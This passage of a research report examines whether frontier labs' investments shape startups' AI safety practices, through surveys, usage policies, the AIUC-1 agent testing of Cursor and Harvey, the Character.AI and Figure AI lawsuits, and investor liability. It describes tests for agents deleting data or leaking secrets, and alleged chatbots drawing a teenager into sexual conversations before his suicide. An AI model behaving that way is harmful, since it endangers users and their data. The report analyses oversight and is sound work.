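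The share of startups with ethics principles also varied by customer industry, from 52% to 91%. A startup that sells software to hospitals may need a partner's data to train its model and a set of ethics principles to satisfy the hospitals' lawyers. It would then have both a data partner and principles, even if the partner never mentioned ethics. The regression doesn't control for customer industry, although Bessen and colleagues conclude that startups probably follow norms from their customers' industries or from technology firms.

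Startups in the survey that had changed their staffing or deleted data to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, were 24 points more likely to have principles. The gap for startups with a data-sharing tie was 23 points. The two characteristics were nearly unrelated, so the GDPR result does not simply reflect the tie. It has the same weakness, because conscientious founders may comply with privacy law more thoroughly and also write principles. But if the 23-point gap is taken as evidence that technology firms spread norms, the 24-point gap should be taken as evidence that law spreads them about as well.

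A better study would establish whether the tie or the ethics policy came first. This should be easier for investments than for other ties, because funding rounds usually have public dates. Archived copies of a startup's website could show when its policy first appeared, so the researchers wouldn't have to rely on a founder's memory.

### Competition for AI scientists

*Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices* (Ahmed and Jia, 2024) uses such archived pages to study a different influence, the scientists companies want to hire. Ahmed and Jia's team searched the web for the responsible AI principles of 8,734 companies that held AI patents or advertised AI jobs in the United States, and found them for only 125 (1.4%).

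That is hard to reconcile with the 58% in the startup survey. The two studies covered different companies, and Ahmed and Jia counted only principles published in English on a company's official website, while a founder answering the survey could count an internal document. Founders may also have overstated their companies' principles, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. Many of the principles that startups reported in 2021 were probably not visible to outsiders, so a study of published policies alone will miss them.

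Ahmed and Jia argue that AI scientists tend to favor responsible AI principles and are scarce enough to get what they want. To test this, they measured each company's demand for scientists by counting job advertisements that required a PhD and AI skills. A one-unit increase in demand on their logarithmic scale was associated with 22% higher odds of having principles. This is a modest difference, equivalent to going from a 5% chance of having principles to about 6%.

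The more detailed results fit their explanation. Among AI jobs, the link appeared only for those in deep learning, the branch of AI behind today's models, which had the worst shortage of experts at the time. Companies that published more research with universities also had higher odds of adopting principles, by about 28% for each unit on a similar scale, while the number of AI patents a company held made no difference. Companies that need researchers thus seem to face more of this pressure than those that only use AI in their products.

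This finding may not apply to startups. Of the 125 companies with principles, 86 were publicly traded. The regressions needed data on revenue and research spending, which left only 496 observations, most of them probably from listed companies. Ahmed and Jia also acknowledge that doing AI research might make a company more aware of possible harms. They found that demand for deep learning scientists still mattered after controlling for the company's research, but they can't rule out every cause of this kind.

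Their study didn't look at investors or data partners, but it matters here because hiring is another possible source of selection. A startup that competes with OpenAI and Google for the same researchers has to offer what those researchers expect, and it is also an obvious target for a lab's investment.

The text of a company's principles is weak evidence of where they came from. Ahmed and Jia compared the texts and found that most companies covered the same few subjects, mainly privacy, transparency, fairness and bias. A startup whose principles resemble Google's could easily have copied them from another company.

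### Do later investors reward careful startups?

Impink (2024) looked at funding from the other direction, asking whether startups that behaved ethically later raised more venture capital. Having an ethics policy made no difference to later funding, and he called it a weak signal. But startups that had dropped data, turned down business or hired programmers from minority groups tended to raise more.

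If investors reward conduct and ignore documents, founders have a reason to act well even when no contract requires it. This would support the idea that startups adopt norms in anticipation of later funders. However, Impink presented these results in slides that don't give the effect sizes or controls. A successful startup can afford to refuse a customer and is also more likely to attract investors. A startup that is hiring quickly will probably hire more programmers from every group, and investors may be responding to its growth. Venture firms also might not have known about the data a startup dropped.

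More recently, *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reported that 73% of 56 venture capital investors believed companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. The organizations behind the survey promote responsible investment in AI, so the investors who took part may care more about it than most. Even in this group, according to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, only 14% rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risks as "good", and 27% thought they had enough in-house expertise. Investors who can't assess these risks will struggle to reward startups that manage them well.

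A frontier lab employs people who test models, so it could examine a startup's safety work far better than a typical venture firm can. A lab's investment might therefore have a different effect from the institutional funding in the 2021 survey, but none of these studies tests this.

### From principles to tests

Written rules have become more common since 2021. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies that drew on interviews, surveys and workshops with people who work on AI. Studies from 2023 onward more often described formal policies, specialized staff and regular checks for bias, while earlier studies described improvised efforts by a few committed employees. The 23-point gap in 2021 may therefore have narrowed simply because more startups now have principles.

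Startups have found it harder than large companies to put such rules into practice. In several of the studies, people at startups knew they should check their models for bias or make them easier to explain, but pressure to survive and ship products left little time for it. Large companies could give the work to a dedicated team.

The review also identifies four main things that persuade a company's leaders to support this work: making it less laborious, showing that it protects long-term profit and reputation, demand from customers, and the prospect of regulation. Investors are not on the list, but this doesn't rule out their influence, because most of the studies asked employees, who may rarely hear what investors say to the chief executive. Their absence is consistent with the 2021 survey, in which customers' industries and privacy law seemed to matter at least as much as a startup's funding.

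Even a company that acts on its principles may never test a model for dangerous abilities. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) surveyed product managers, the people who decide what a software product should do, about their use of generative AI. Around 80% had adopted at least one responsible practice, but far more had taken ethics training (42.6%) than had done adversarial testing (14.2%), in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The survey was not limited to startups, and respondents answered for themselves rather than their companies, so a colleague may have done the testing. Still, a gap would make sense, because training takes an afternoon, while a serious test needs skilled people and can delay a launch.

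Testing whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon requires even rarer expertise. A startup that adopted principles on bias and privacy in 2021 may have become more willing to run such tests, but it would still have had to learn almost everything about how to do them. A lab with a stake in the startup could teach it. The 2021 survey doesn't show whether any lab did, because it had no questions about labs' stakes in startups or about these tests.

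## What do lab-backed startups publish about safety?

A startup's public documents are a narrower source than a survey of founders, but anyone can check them. They can show whether a lab-backed startup promises anything that its rivals don't.

Harvey and Cursor both took early money from the OpenAI Startup Fund, but their ties to frontier labs now differ. OpenAI still backed Harvey, a legal software company, in August 2026 (The Next Web, *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*). Lightspeed and Diffusion led Harvey's $550 million funding round the following month (Stanciuc, 2026, *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*). SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). SpaceX also owns SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, the lab that makes the Grok models.

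Their closest rivals are Legora, which also sells AI software to lawyers, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Private companies don't have to publish full shareholder lists, so it isn't certain that these two have no lab investor. The table shows what the four companies say publicly, with a dash where the answer is unknown.

| | Harvey | Legora | Cursor | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
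| Link to a frontier lab | OpenAI is an investor | Not confirmed | OpenAI's fund invested early; SpaceX now owns it | Not confirmed |
| Publishes a usage policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Date of that policy | December 26, 2025 | Undated; an earlier version is from January 22, 2025 | Undated; in use on August 12, 2026 | January 15, 2026 |
| Passes on its model suppliers' rules | Not in its usage policy | – | Yes | Yes, since November 2025 |
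| Reports safety tests | Yes, for a certificate | – | Yes, for a certificate | – |
| Uses outside testers | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Gives an address for reporting harmful output | Not in its usage policy | – | Not in its usage policy | Yes |
| Says when it would withhold a release | Not in its usage policy | – | Not in its usage policy | Not in its usage policy |

Two lab-backed companies are far too few to measure an effect. Both sell software to businesses, so they are a poor guide to Ambience Healthcare, which sells to hospitals, or to a company that makes robots. A company may also test its products carefully without publishing anything about it.

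### Cursor took its rules from its new owner

Cursor's *Acceptable Use Policy* is nearly identical to the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, the lab that SpaceX owns. Cursor's customers can use the service freely as long as they "use it to be a good human", a phrase that also appears in SpaceXSI's policy. The lists of banned uses match almost line by line, and some of the bans, such as those on animal cruelty and "undressing or nudifying real persons", suit a chatbot that makes images better than a code editor.

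The startup almost certainly got the wording from the lab. An older version, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, opens with the same sentences under the lab's former name. Cursor was using the text by August 12, two days before the sale closed. According to Cursor (2026), the acquisition process began in April with a partnership on training models. It isn't clear what rules Cursor had before, so the new text may have made its policy stricter or looser.

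Cursor's current policy follows SpaceXSI's wording, which is strong evidence that ownership can lead a startup to adopt a frontier lab's written policy. But SpaceX was buying the whole company, which gave it far more power than an investor with a small stake. OpenAI's fund invested in Cursor early, yet the policy doesn't follow OpenAI's wording.

The borrowed text includes one rule aimed at catastrophic harm, which bars Cursor's customers from using its service to develop biological weapons, chemical weapons or weapons of mass destruction. Harvey and Cognition don't mention such weapons in their policies, though both ban illegal uses. The rule adds little when a Cursor customer chooses one of OpenAI's models, because OpenAI already bans weapons development. It matters more for the models Cursor trains itself, which an outside supplier's policy may not cover.

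Cursor left out other parts of the lab's policy. SpaceXSI tells people how to report harmful content, through a menu in Grok or by email, but Cursor's version has no such section. SpaceXSI also lets people bypass its safeguards if they belong to an "official Red Team" it has authorized to attack those safeguards. Cursor allows this only with its written consent.

Cursor also seems to have adopted at least one rule without much thought. It forbids customers from accessing the service through "a bot, script, or otherwise", but sells a feature called Automations. SpaceXSI forbids only unauthorized automation. Cursor's rule appears to conflict with its own product, so the company probably doesn't enforce every line of its policy. The shared text is therefore weak evidence of shared practice.

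### Suppliers' rules reach rivals too

Coding companies pass on their suppliers' usage policies whether or not those suppliers are known to have invested in them. If a Cursor customer picks another company's model, that company's policy applies alongside Cursor's own. Zed, a competing code editor, does the same in its *Acceptable Use Policies* (2026), which lists the policies of seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Cognition's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) is softer, warning that other companies' models "may be subject to" those companies' rules. Cognition added this warning in November 2025, four months after it bought Windsurf, which offered several labs' models. It probably added the warning because it now sold a product that used those models.

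For years Harvey sent customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Anthropic's *Legal AI platform* advertises Harvey as "Powered by Claude". Yet Harvey's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) doesn't name a model supplier or tell customers to follow a supplier's rules. It contains Harvey's own versions of some of those rules. For example, customers may not "provide legal advice without human review" or make automated decisions that seriously affect a person's rights without human supervision. The second rule closely resembles one of Google's, which Google could require Harvey to follow without owning part of the company.

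Thomson Reuters, an established competitor of Harvey, is more explicit. It requires its legal customers to comply with any usage policy that its AI suppliers publish for the models those customers use. A lawyer at a firm that buys Harvey may never learn that such a policy exists, but Harvey would still have to answer to its suppliers for what the lawyer does.

Harvey's *Platform Agreement* (2026) also promises that outside companies processing customers' data, other than cloud storage providers, won't keep it for human review. Law firms have good reason to want this promise, because they handle their clients' secrets. But a model supplier that can't keep or read the prompts will find it harder to notice misuse, though it could still run automated checks while processing a request.

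Harvey's *Service Terms* (2026) makes an exception for some optional features, called Covered AI Services. If a firm's administrator turns them on, suppliers may keep the firm's material and review it "to enforce their acceptable use policies". The customer therefore has some control over how much its suppliers can see. Here, better data protection makes a safety rule harder to enforce.

Cognition, the rival, has the clearest channel for reporting harm. It asks people to email it if they find output that is "inaccurate, biased or harmful", or if they think another user has broken the rules. Harvey and Cursor have no equivalent in their usage policies. A law firm that pays for Harvey can presumably complain to its account manager, so the omission matters less than it would for a consumer chatbot, but a person harmed by a Harvey customer's decision would not have that option.

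### Security certificates and safety tests

Startups write a good deal about security, but most of it concerns customers' data. Harvey's *For the Most Sensitive Matters* calls the protection of that data a "non-negotiable principle", and Legora's *Security Policy* (2025) explains how Legora will keep its customers' and their clients' information secure. The usual evidence is a set of certificates and audits:

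- **SOC 2 Type II** is an auditor's report on whether a company's controls, such as limits on who can open customer files, worked over a period of time.
- **ISO 27001** is an international standard for managing information security.
- **A penetration test** is an attempt by hired specialists to break into the company's systems.

A safety test examines what the AI does. A coding agent can run on well-protected servers and still delete a customer's database because it misunderstood an instruction. In *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, Moras writes from the company's side that existing security certificates "do less to evaluate how an agent itself behaves in practice". ISO 42001, a newer standard that Harvey and Cursor both meet, covers how a company manages its AI work, so a company can meet it without showing that any particular model is safe.

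AIUC-1 comes closer to a safety test because it combines an audit of a company's procedures with adversarial testing of its product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a venture-funded startup, launched this certificate in 2025 for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

Cursor hired the audit firm Schellman to review its controls. Evaluators then tested Cursor's agents in several thousand scenarios over two rounds, with a typical business customer's settings. They checked whether the agents would write insecure code, reveal passwords and other secrets, run unsafe commands or delete data. Cursor passed, and to keep its certificate it must repeat the tests at least every quarter and the full audit every year. Harvey also underwent independent tests against the same standard, which lists 86 categories of risk and 73 of attack, including invented facts and data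 leaks.

These tests are much better evidence of practice than a usage policy, but they are hard for an outsider to judge because Cursor provides the detailed results only through its trust portal, a site where customers can check its security. Moras doesn't say how often the safeguards failed, or whether Cursor fixed anything between the two rounds. The critical review *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that a company can satisfy some of the safety controls with documents alone.

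AIUC-1 covers more than the customer's own interests. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, it calls for safeguards against cyberattacks and threats to national security. But testing a product's safeguards doesn't measure what the underlying model could do if somebody removed them. Frontier labs try to measure that when they test for dangerous abilities, and a startup that only pays to use another company's model has to rely on that company to have run those tests.

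Cursor restricts outsiders who want to check the results themselves. Its *Terms of Service* forbids customers to probe the service for weaknesses, and its usage policy bans adversarial prompting. Customers can publish benchmark results only if they include everything needed to repeat the test. That condition is reasonable, and good researchers would meet it anyway, but the two bans mean that an independent evaluator needs Cursor's permission to do what the certificate's testers did.

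The same terms put most of the risk on the customer. Anyone who lets Cursor run code without approving it first is "assuming all risks associated with the execution of automatically generated code", including lost data. Cursor evidently takes this danger seriously, since it has paid for tests of it, but it doesn't promise to cover customers' losses if the safeguards fail.

### When a startup trains its own model

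Harvey and Cursor now train their own models as well as using other companies'. A startup that does this can no longer cite OpenAI's or Anthropic's tests for the models it trains, because its training may have changed how they behave. Both companies started from open-weight models made by the Chinese lab Moonshot. *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush) describes how Cursor trained its coding model from Kimi K2.5, first on more code and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results.

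Harvey built its model, Tenet, on Kimi K3. The *Tenet Research Preview* describes two months of training on about 1,750 simulated legal tasks. Another AI model graded each attempt against a list of points that good legal work should contain, and Harvey also rewarded Tenet for keeping its answers short. On legal tasks that Harvey had kept out of training, Tenet completed almost twice as many as Kimi K3 did.

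The main text of Harvey's Tenet announcement covers legal skill and cost but not safety. Harvey doesn't say whether the training weakened the original model's refusals, or whether Tenet is more willing to help with fraud than the models it would replace. Customers can't easily rely on tests of the original model, Kimi K3, either. NVIDIA, which also offers Kimi K3, lists the model's benchmark scores but marks the collection, labeling and properties of the testing data as "undisclosed".

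Harvey presents Tenet as research and says it is still working to bring such models into its product, although The Next Web reported that Harvey had "stopped renting the thing its business depends on". If Harvey is still preparing Tenet for wider use, it has time to publish safety tests first. In September it bought Guardrails AI, whose software checks the output of AI models, so it may also have gained people who can run those tests.

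A company can do such tests on a short schedule. Thomson Reuters built its Thomson models from open-weight Qwen models in three months, and it lists "adversarial safety studies" among the work it did in that time. It is much larger and older than Harvey, so it may have more staff to spare. Still, OpenAI's investment did not lead Harvey to say more about safety in its announcement than this established rival did.

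Tenet also shows how little control the investment gives OpenAI over Harvey's choice of model. According to The Next Web, Tenet is designed to replace OpenAI's models in Harvey's product. Where it replaces them, OpenAI's usage policy will no longer apply, although OpenAI will still own its shares in Harvey.

### What customers and regulators would explain anyway

Customer demand is the most likely reason for the certificates. When Harvey announced its ISO 42001 certificate, its head of trust, Joshua McKibben, said that AI risk and security were "at the center of every conversation we have with customers." Moras similarly writes that large companies need stronger evidence about how agents behave under pressure, and that 70% of the Fortune 500 use Cursor. Even the critical review of AIUC-1 gives buyers' requests as the clearest reason for a company to seek it.

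The timing of Cursor's certifications is consistent with some influence from SpaceX. In June 2026 Cursor's *Security* page listed only a SOC 2 report. By the end of August, Cursor had added AIUC-1, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, and it announced AIUC-1 one day before the sale closed. But Harvey, which SpaceX does not own, also earned AIUC-1 and ISO 42001. OpenAI has invested in both Cursor and Harvey, so it could have encouraged them, though there is no sign that it did. If Legora and Cognition have also sought AIUC-1, customer demand would be enough to explain why Cursor and Harvey did.

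Law and professional duty account for much of Harvey's usage policy. Harvey bans social scoring and the exploitation of people's age or disability, both of which the EU's AI Act prohibits. Customers in the European Union also can't use Harvey to decide on school admissions or, if they are judges, to apply the law to a case. The AI Act classes these uses as high-risk, so allowing them would bring Harvey extra legal duties. Lawyers are also responsible for the advice they give, whoever or whatever drafted it, so Legora's *Acceptable Use Policy* tells them to verify Legora's output and use their own professional judgment. Harvey similarly requires human review.

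Customers have less reason, however, to demand protection against harm to other people. A law firm will pay for protection against leaked files and invented court cases because it would suffer from either. It has much less reason to pay for a test of whether Harvey's model could help a stranger plan an attack, or to ask what result would make Harvey delay a launch. Harvey, Cursor and Cognition do not state in their usage policies what results would make them delay one. An investor that cared about this could ask on the public's behalf, but neither Harvey, in which OpenAI has a stake, nor Cursor, which SpaceX owns, has yet published an answer.

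## What happened when backed companies were accused of unsafe products?

Lawsuits can reveal information missing from a startup's published policies, such as internal warnings and what the company told its investors. Families sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Google, which had supplied and partly financed it. A former employee sued Figure AI, a robot maker whose investors include Microsoft. Much of the detail comes from the plaintiffs' complaints, so it is alleged rather than proven.

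### The chatbot Google wouldn't release

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on chatbots at Google before they founded Character.AI. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) describes this early history, taking the plaintiff's account as true without deciding whether it is. In 2021 the two engineers asked Google to release LaMDA, a model that could hold open-ended conversations. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google employees had warned that people would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words.

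The two engineers left that November, and their company launched its own chatbot about a year later. Shazeer later complained of "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun", according to Futurism's *Bureaucracy Case Study*. The founders knew Google's safety norm well and left at least partly to get away from it, though people who change jobs can also spread such norms.

In May 2023, Google began supplying Character.AI with cloud computing, including specialized AI chips, and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. Character.AI was therefore close to being a backed startup, although Google held a loan rather than shares. That November, Google's app store named Character.AI its first "Best with AI" app, Futurism reported.

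In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive license to Character.AI's technology. It rehired both founders and about 30 of their colleagues, and gave up the note. Most of the staff stayed to run the app, and the company's former general counsel became interim chief executive, according to The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI*. Google has since said it owns no part of the company (TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*).

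Google declined to launch this kind of chatbot under its own name, but it supplied, promoted and licensed one that another company launched. The plaintiff alleged that this arrangement was deliberate, and that the founders set up Character.AI to get around Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand. No court has tested that claim. Even if nobody planned it, a deal like this lets a lab benefit from a product that its own rules would have stopped.

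### Could Google be liable?

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app, and that chatbots imitating *Game of Thrones* characters had held sexual conversations with him. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024.

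The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At this stage a judge decides only whether the plaintiff's account, if true, would support a legal claim. In May 2025 the court let nearly all of the case proceed. It dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reported. The court declined, for the time being, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. It allowed product liability claims over the app's design, including its lack of age checks, but not over the ideas its characters expressed.

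Google argued that it had not made or distributed the app, and that investing in a company and selling it services did not make Google an accomplice. The court disagreed on two grounds.

Under Florida law, the maker of a component can be liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially took part in building it into a product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI's model, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. Google would not have been liable as a component maker if Character.AI had merely used ideas that Google had made public.

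To claim that Google aided and abetted Character.AI, Garcia had to allege that Character.AI did something wrong, that Google actually knew about it, and that Google gave substantial help. The court pointed to Google's internal research into LaMDA's dangers to support the allegation of knowledge. It noted that routine business services don't count as substantial help, but the complaint alleged that Google had tailored its cloud services to Character.AI's needs and offered them only to highly sophisticated customers.

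Google said it strongly disagreed with the ruling, that it and Character.AI were "entirely separate", and that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it.

The court's reasoning about what Google knew is the most doubtful part of the ruling. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, points out that the court could not yet consider what Google or Character.AI had done about the problem since 2021. If Google believed the problem had been fixed, the claim might have failed later. Knowing that a type of chatbot can mislead people is also different from knowing that a particular app is harming children.

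Dupré reports in *Before Google Was Blamed for the Suicide of a Teen Chatbot User* that, months before the 2024 license deal, Google's own scientists published a paper warning that AI companions could harm children and that a user might be "persuaded to take their own life". The paper shows that some people at Google understood the general danger, but not that they told the people who negotiated the deal or that anyone asked Character.AI for changes.

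In January 2026, Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle the case and four others before it reached a verdict (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The terms are undisclosed, and the filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The earlier ruling therefore shows that a claim against a lab that finances and supplies a startup can survive an early challenge, but not that Google was responsible for anyone's death.

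### What made Character.AI change?

The dates of Character.AI's main changes for younger users give some idea of who caused them.

| Date | Change | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | End of the 12-and-over age rating | Google's license deal, in the same month |
| After October 2024 | Safety updates | News of Garcia's lawsuit |
| October 2025 | Ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, with age checks | More lawsuits and an FTC inquiry into chatbots and children |
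| December 2026 | Exclusion of under-18s' accounts from the company's sale | Objections from 42 attorneys general |

The ban on open-ended chats was the biggest change, because it removed the app's central feature for children. Character.AI said it set "a precedent that prioritizes teen safety". The families' lawyers doubted that the company would implement the ban well and worried about children who had grown emotionally dependent on the chatbots and would suddenly lose them. Google had given up its note more than a year earlier, so lawsuits and regulators explain the ban much better than an investor's request does.

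The new age rating is the only change whose timing fits Google's involvement. It came before Garcia sued, so the lawsuit itself can't have caused it. But in the same month as the rating change, the founders left and a lawyer took over as chief executive, and either event could have led to a more cautious rating. The court describes the change without giving a reason for it.

Google also had power over Character.AI that did not depend on financing it. Google makes all developers in its app store, whether or not it has funded them, responsible for ensuring that their AI apps don't generate content that may exploit or abuse children. If Google had threatened to remove Character.AI's app, it would have been acting as a retailer rather than an investor, much as Amazon did when it pulled AI toys from its store.

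Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). In its court filings, the company said that legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy but that the business was unsustainable even without them (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026).

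The winning bids came to a little over $52 million, about 2% of what Google had agreed to pay for the license two years earlier. Disney bid $20 million for a license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. An entity called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the app, its brand and its models. A judge made Character.AI reveal that an investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind this bidder (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

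The attorneys general objected because Character.AI holds the private conversations of more than 21 million American accounts. They say 2.1 million belong to minors. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a draft of the sale contract left out all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia wanted. Character.AI now says that minors' accounts and data will not go to the buyer.

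The future of the ban on open-ended chats is less clear. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says the buyer is committed to maintaining its "high safety and privacy standards" but doesn't mention the ban. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8. The new owner could weaken the ban, which took several lawsuits to produce, unless the court's order or a law requires keeping it.

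### Figure AI's safety road map

Figure AI makes humanoid robots, so an unsafe product could injure someone directly. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on November 21, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reported his central claim, that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

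Gruendel alleges that tests showed one of Figure's robots could hit with far more force than it takes to fracture an adult's skull, according to DDG's summary of the complaint. He also alleges that another robot struck a refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee, that Figure had no formal system for recording near misses, and that the company removed a safety feature because of how it looked.

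Figure had asked Gruendel to present a "safety road map" to two prospective investors, who then funded the company, according to CNBC's report on the suit, republished by Newsio (2025). Gruendel says the plan contributed to their decision and that he warned executives not to "downgrade" it. He alleges that Figure "gutted" the plan in the same month that it closed the funding round (VnExpress' *Engineer says he was fired after warning*), and that this could look like fraud.

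A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that Gruendel's claims were false and that the company had dismissed him for poor performance, KMJournal reported. Gruendel says executives cited a vague change in business direction when they dismissed him. He wants a jury trial.

The round is almost certainly the one Parkway Venture Capital led in September 2025, which valued Figure at $39 billion. The order of events within that month is uncertain, and establishing whether the investors had already paid when the company allegedly cut the plan would require evidence from Figure's records.

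Microsoft and Nvidia invested in Figure in early 2024, at a valuation of about $2.6 billion, and probably still held shares at the time of the alleged cut. The data company Sacra also lists both, along with the OpenAI Startup Fund, as investors in the September 2025 round, but this is weaker evidence because it doesn't come from the investors themselves. It is also unclear whether either of the two investors who saw the road map was a frontier lab. The case is therefore better evidence about how investors lose influence over a startup than about how labs in particular behave.

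If Gruendel is right, investors affected safety at Figure in two opposite ways. The company wrote a serious safety plan partly because investors would look at it. But its leaders also rejected several safety measures because they would have made the robot look less impressive to investors, according to Kalil's account of the complaint in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*. A founder can show investors both a careful plan and an impressive robot, as long as nobody later checks whether the robot was built according to the plan.

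### Before and after the money arrives

An investor has the most power over a startup just before it invests. The startup needs the money and will answer almost any question about safety, and a safety plan takes little more than the time to write it. Once the startup has the money, following the plan may mean delaying a product, and the investor can no longer refuse to pay.

The investor can keep some of its power through the contract. It could use regular reports to check whether the startup is following the plan. Votes or a board seat would let it object, though they may also give it the kind of influence that competition authorities look for. If the investor paid in stages, the startup would risk losing later payments.

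A rough calculation shows why staged payment needs reports to go with it. Suppose a startup would lose $10 million by delaying a product to finish the tests it promised, and the investor still owes it $25 million. The startup's expected loss from skipping the tests is:

chance the investor finds out × chance it then withholds the money × $25 million

With good reports, the investor might have an 80% chance of finding out. If there is a 75% chance that it would then refuse to pay, the startup's expected loss is 0.8 × 0.75 × $25 million = $15 million, so the startup does better by running the tests. Without reports, the chance of finding out might be only 20%, which reduces the expected loss to 0.2 × 0.75 × $25 million = $3.75 million. After the last payment, the expected loss is zero however good the reports are.

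This leaves out other reasons to be careful, such as lawsuits and the wish to raise money again. It also assumes that the startup couldn't replace the investor. Figure's valuation rose fifteenfold in about 18 months, so it could probably have found other investors if one had withheld money over a safety test.

Investors may also be unlikely to withhold the money. Amazon paid OpenAI in full despite the missed milestones, and an investor that wants to keep a valuable partner has the same reason to overlook a missed safety test. Early investors in Figure had another reason to stay silent, because a public complaint about its robots could have lowered the value of their shares, which had just risen steeply.

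No frontier lab is known to have used its stake to make a startup fix an unsafe product. Microsoft's deal with G42 comes closest, but Microsoft set its conditions when it invested, not in response to a product that had hurt someone.

### Why liability cuts both ways

The risk of being sued gives an investor a reason to demand care from a startup, because a harmful product can cost the investor money as well as damage the startup. But some of the steps an investor would take to make a startup safer could also make the investor easier to sue.

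Owning shares in a company carries little legal risk, because American law normally protects shareholders from claims against it. The Florida court explained that a plaintiff can overcome this protection only by showing that shareholders dominated the company so completely that it had no real existence of its own, and that their improper use of it caused the harm. A lab that owns 5% of a startup has far less control than that. Its risk comes from what it knows, what it supplies and what it can control, and a serious safety arrangement can increase all three.

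For aiding and abetting, Garcia had to show that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing. Carelessness in failing to find out would not have been enough. Suppose two labs invest in a company like Figure, and only one requires a monthly report of near misses. If a robot later injures somebody, the lab that read the reports will find it hard to deny that it knew. The lab that never asked has a better defence, although it did less to prevent the injury.

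The court also said that a company owes people a duty of care when it creates a foreseeable risk and is in a position to control that risk. A plaintiff could therefore use an investor's power to veto a release on safety grounds as evidence against the investor. Google's main public defence was that it did not design or manage Character.AI's app, which would have been harder to argue if it had been setting the app's rules for children. There is no evidence that Google stayed out of these decisions for legal reasons, but it had a strong reason to do so once Garcia had sued.

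But asking for safety tests does not itself count as helping with wrongdoing. An investor risks liability under this legal test when it learns of a serious danger and keeps giving substantial help. It can reduce that risk if the contract lets it suspend payments or services after a bad report and it is willing to do so.

The balance also depends on the kind of deal. A fund that invests $1 million in a startup and supplies nothing else can protect itself fairly well by not asking questions, but this doesn't work for a lab that provides a model or specially tailored computing, because a plaintiff may sue it as a supplier anyway, as Garcia sued Google. Ignorance is also a poor defence for that lab if its own researchers have already written about the danger. Records that it demanded precautions and checked on them might help it more, since Goldman thought evidence of corrective measures could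 have changed the outcome for Google.

All of this rests on one trial court's early reading of Florida law, in a case that ended in a settlement. Other courts may rule differently. A legislature could also reduce investors' incentive to stay ignorant by protecting those who ask for safety reports and act on them, or by making large investors responsible for dangers they should have noticed.

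## Can a safety company stay independent when a lab owns part of it?

A lab's stake in a company that examines AI models could affect what the public learns about the labs, as well as how carefully the company behaves. A stake in a legal software company affects, at most, how carefully that company behaves. Goodfire, which took money first from the Anthology Fund and then from Anthropic itself, is the best-documented case of a lab investing in a company that examines AI models.

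Anthropic's stake in Goodfire is probably tiny. Anthropic reportedly contributed $1 million to the $50 million round of April 2025. If that round's investors bought a fifth of Goodfire, Anthropic got 0.4%. Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. If that valuation includes the new money, the new shares made up 12% of the company and diluted Anthropic's 0.4% to about 0.35%. Goodfire did not name Anthropic among the investors in the later round, though its list ends with "and others".

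Menlo's investments may matter more than Anthropic's own stake in Goodfire. A Menlo partner joined Goodfire's board in 2025, and Menlo also owns part of Anthropic. As a director, the partner normally has to act in Goodfire's interests, but Menlo may well have more money at stake in Anthropic.

### An Anthropic-backed company inside OpenAI

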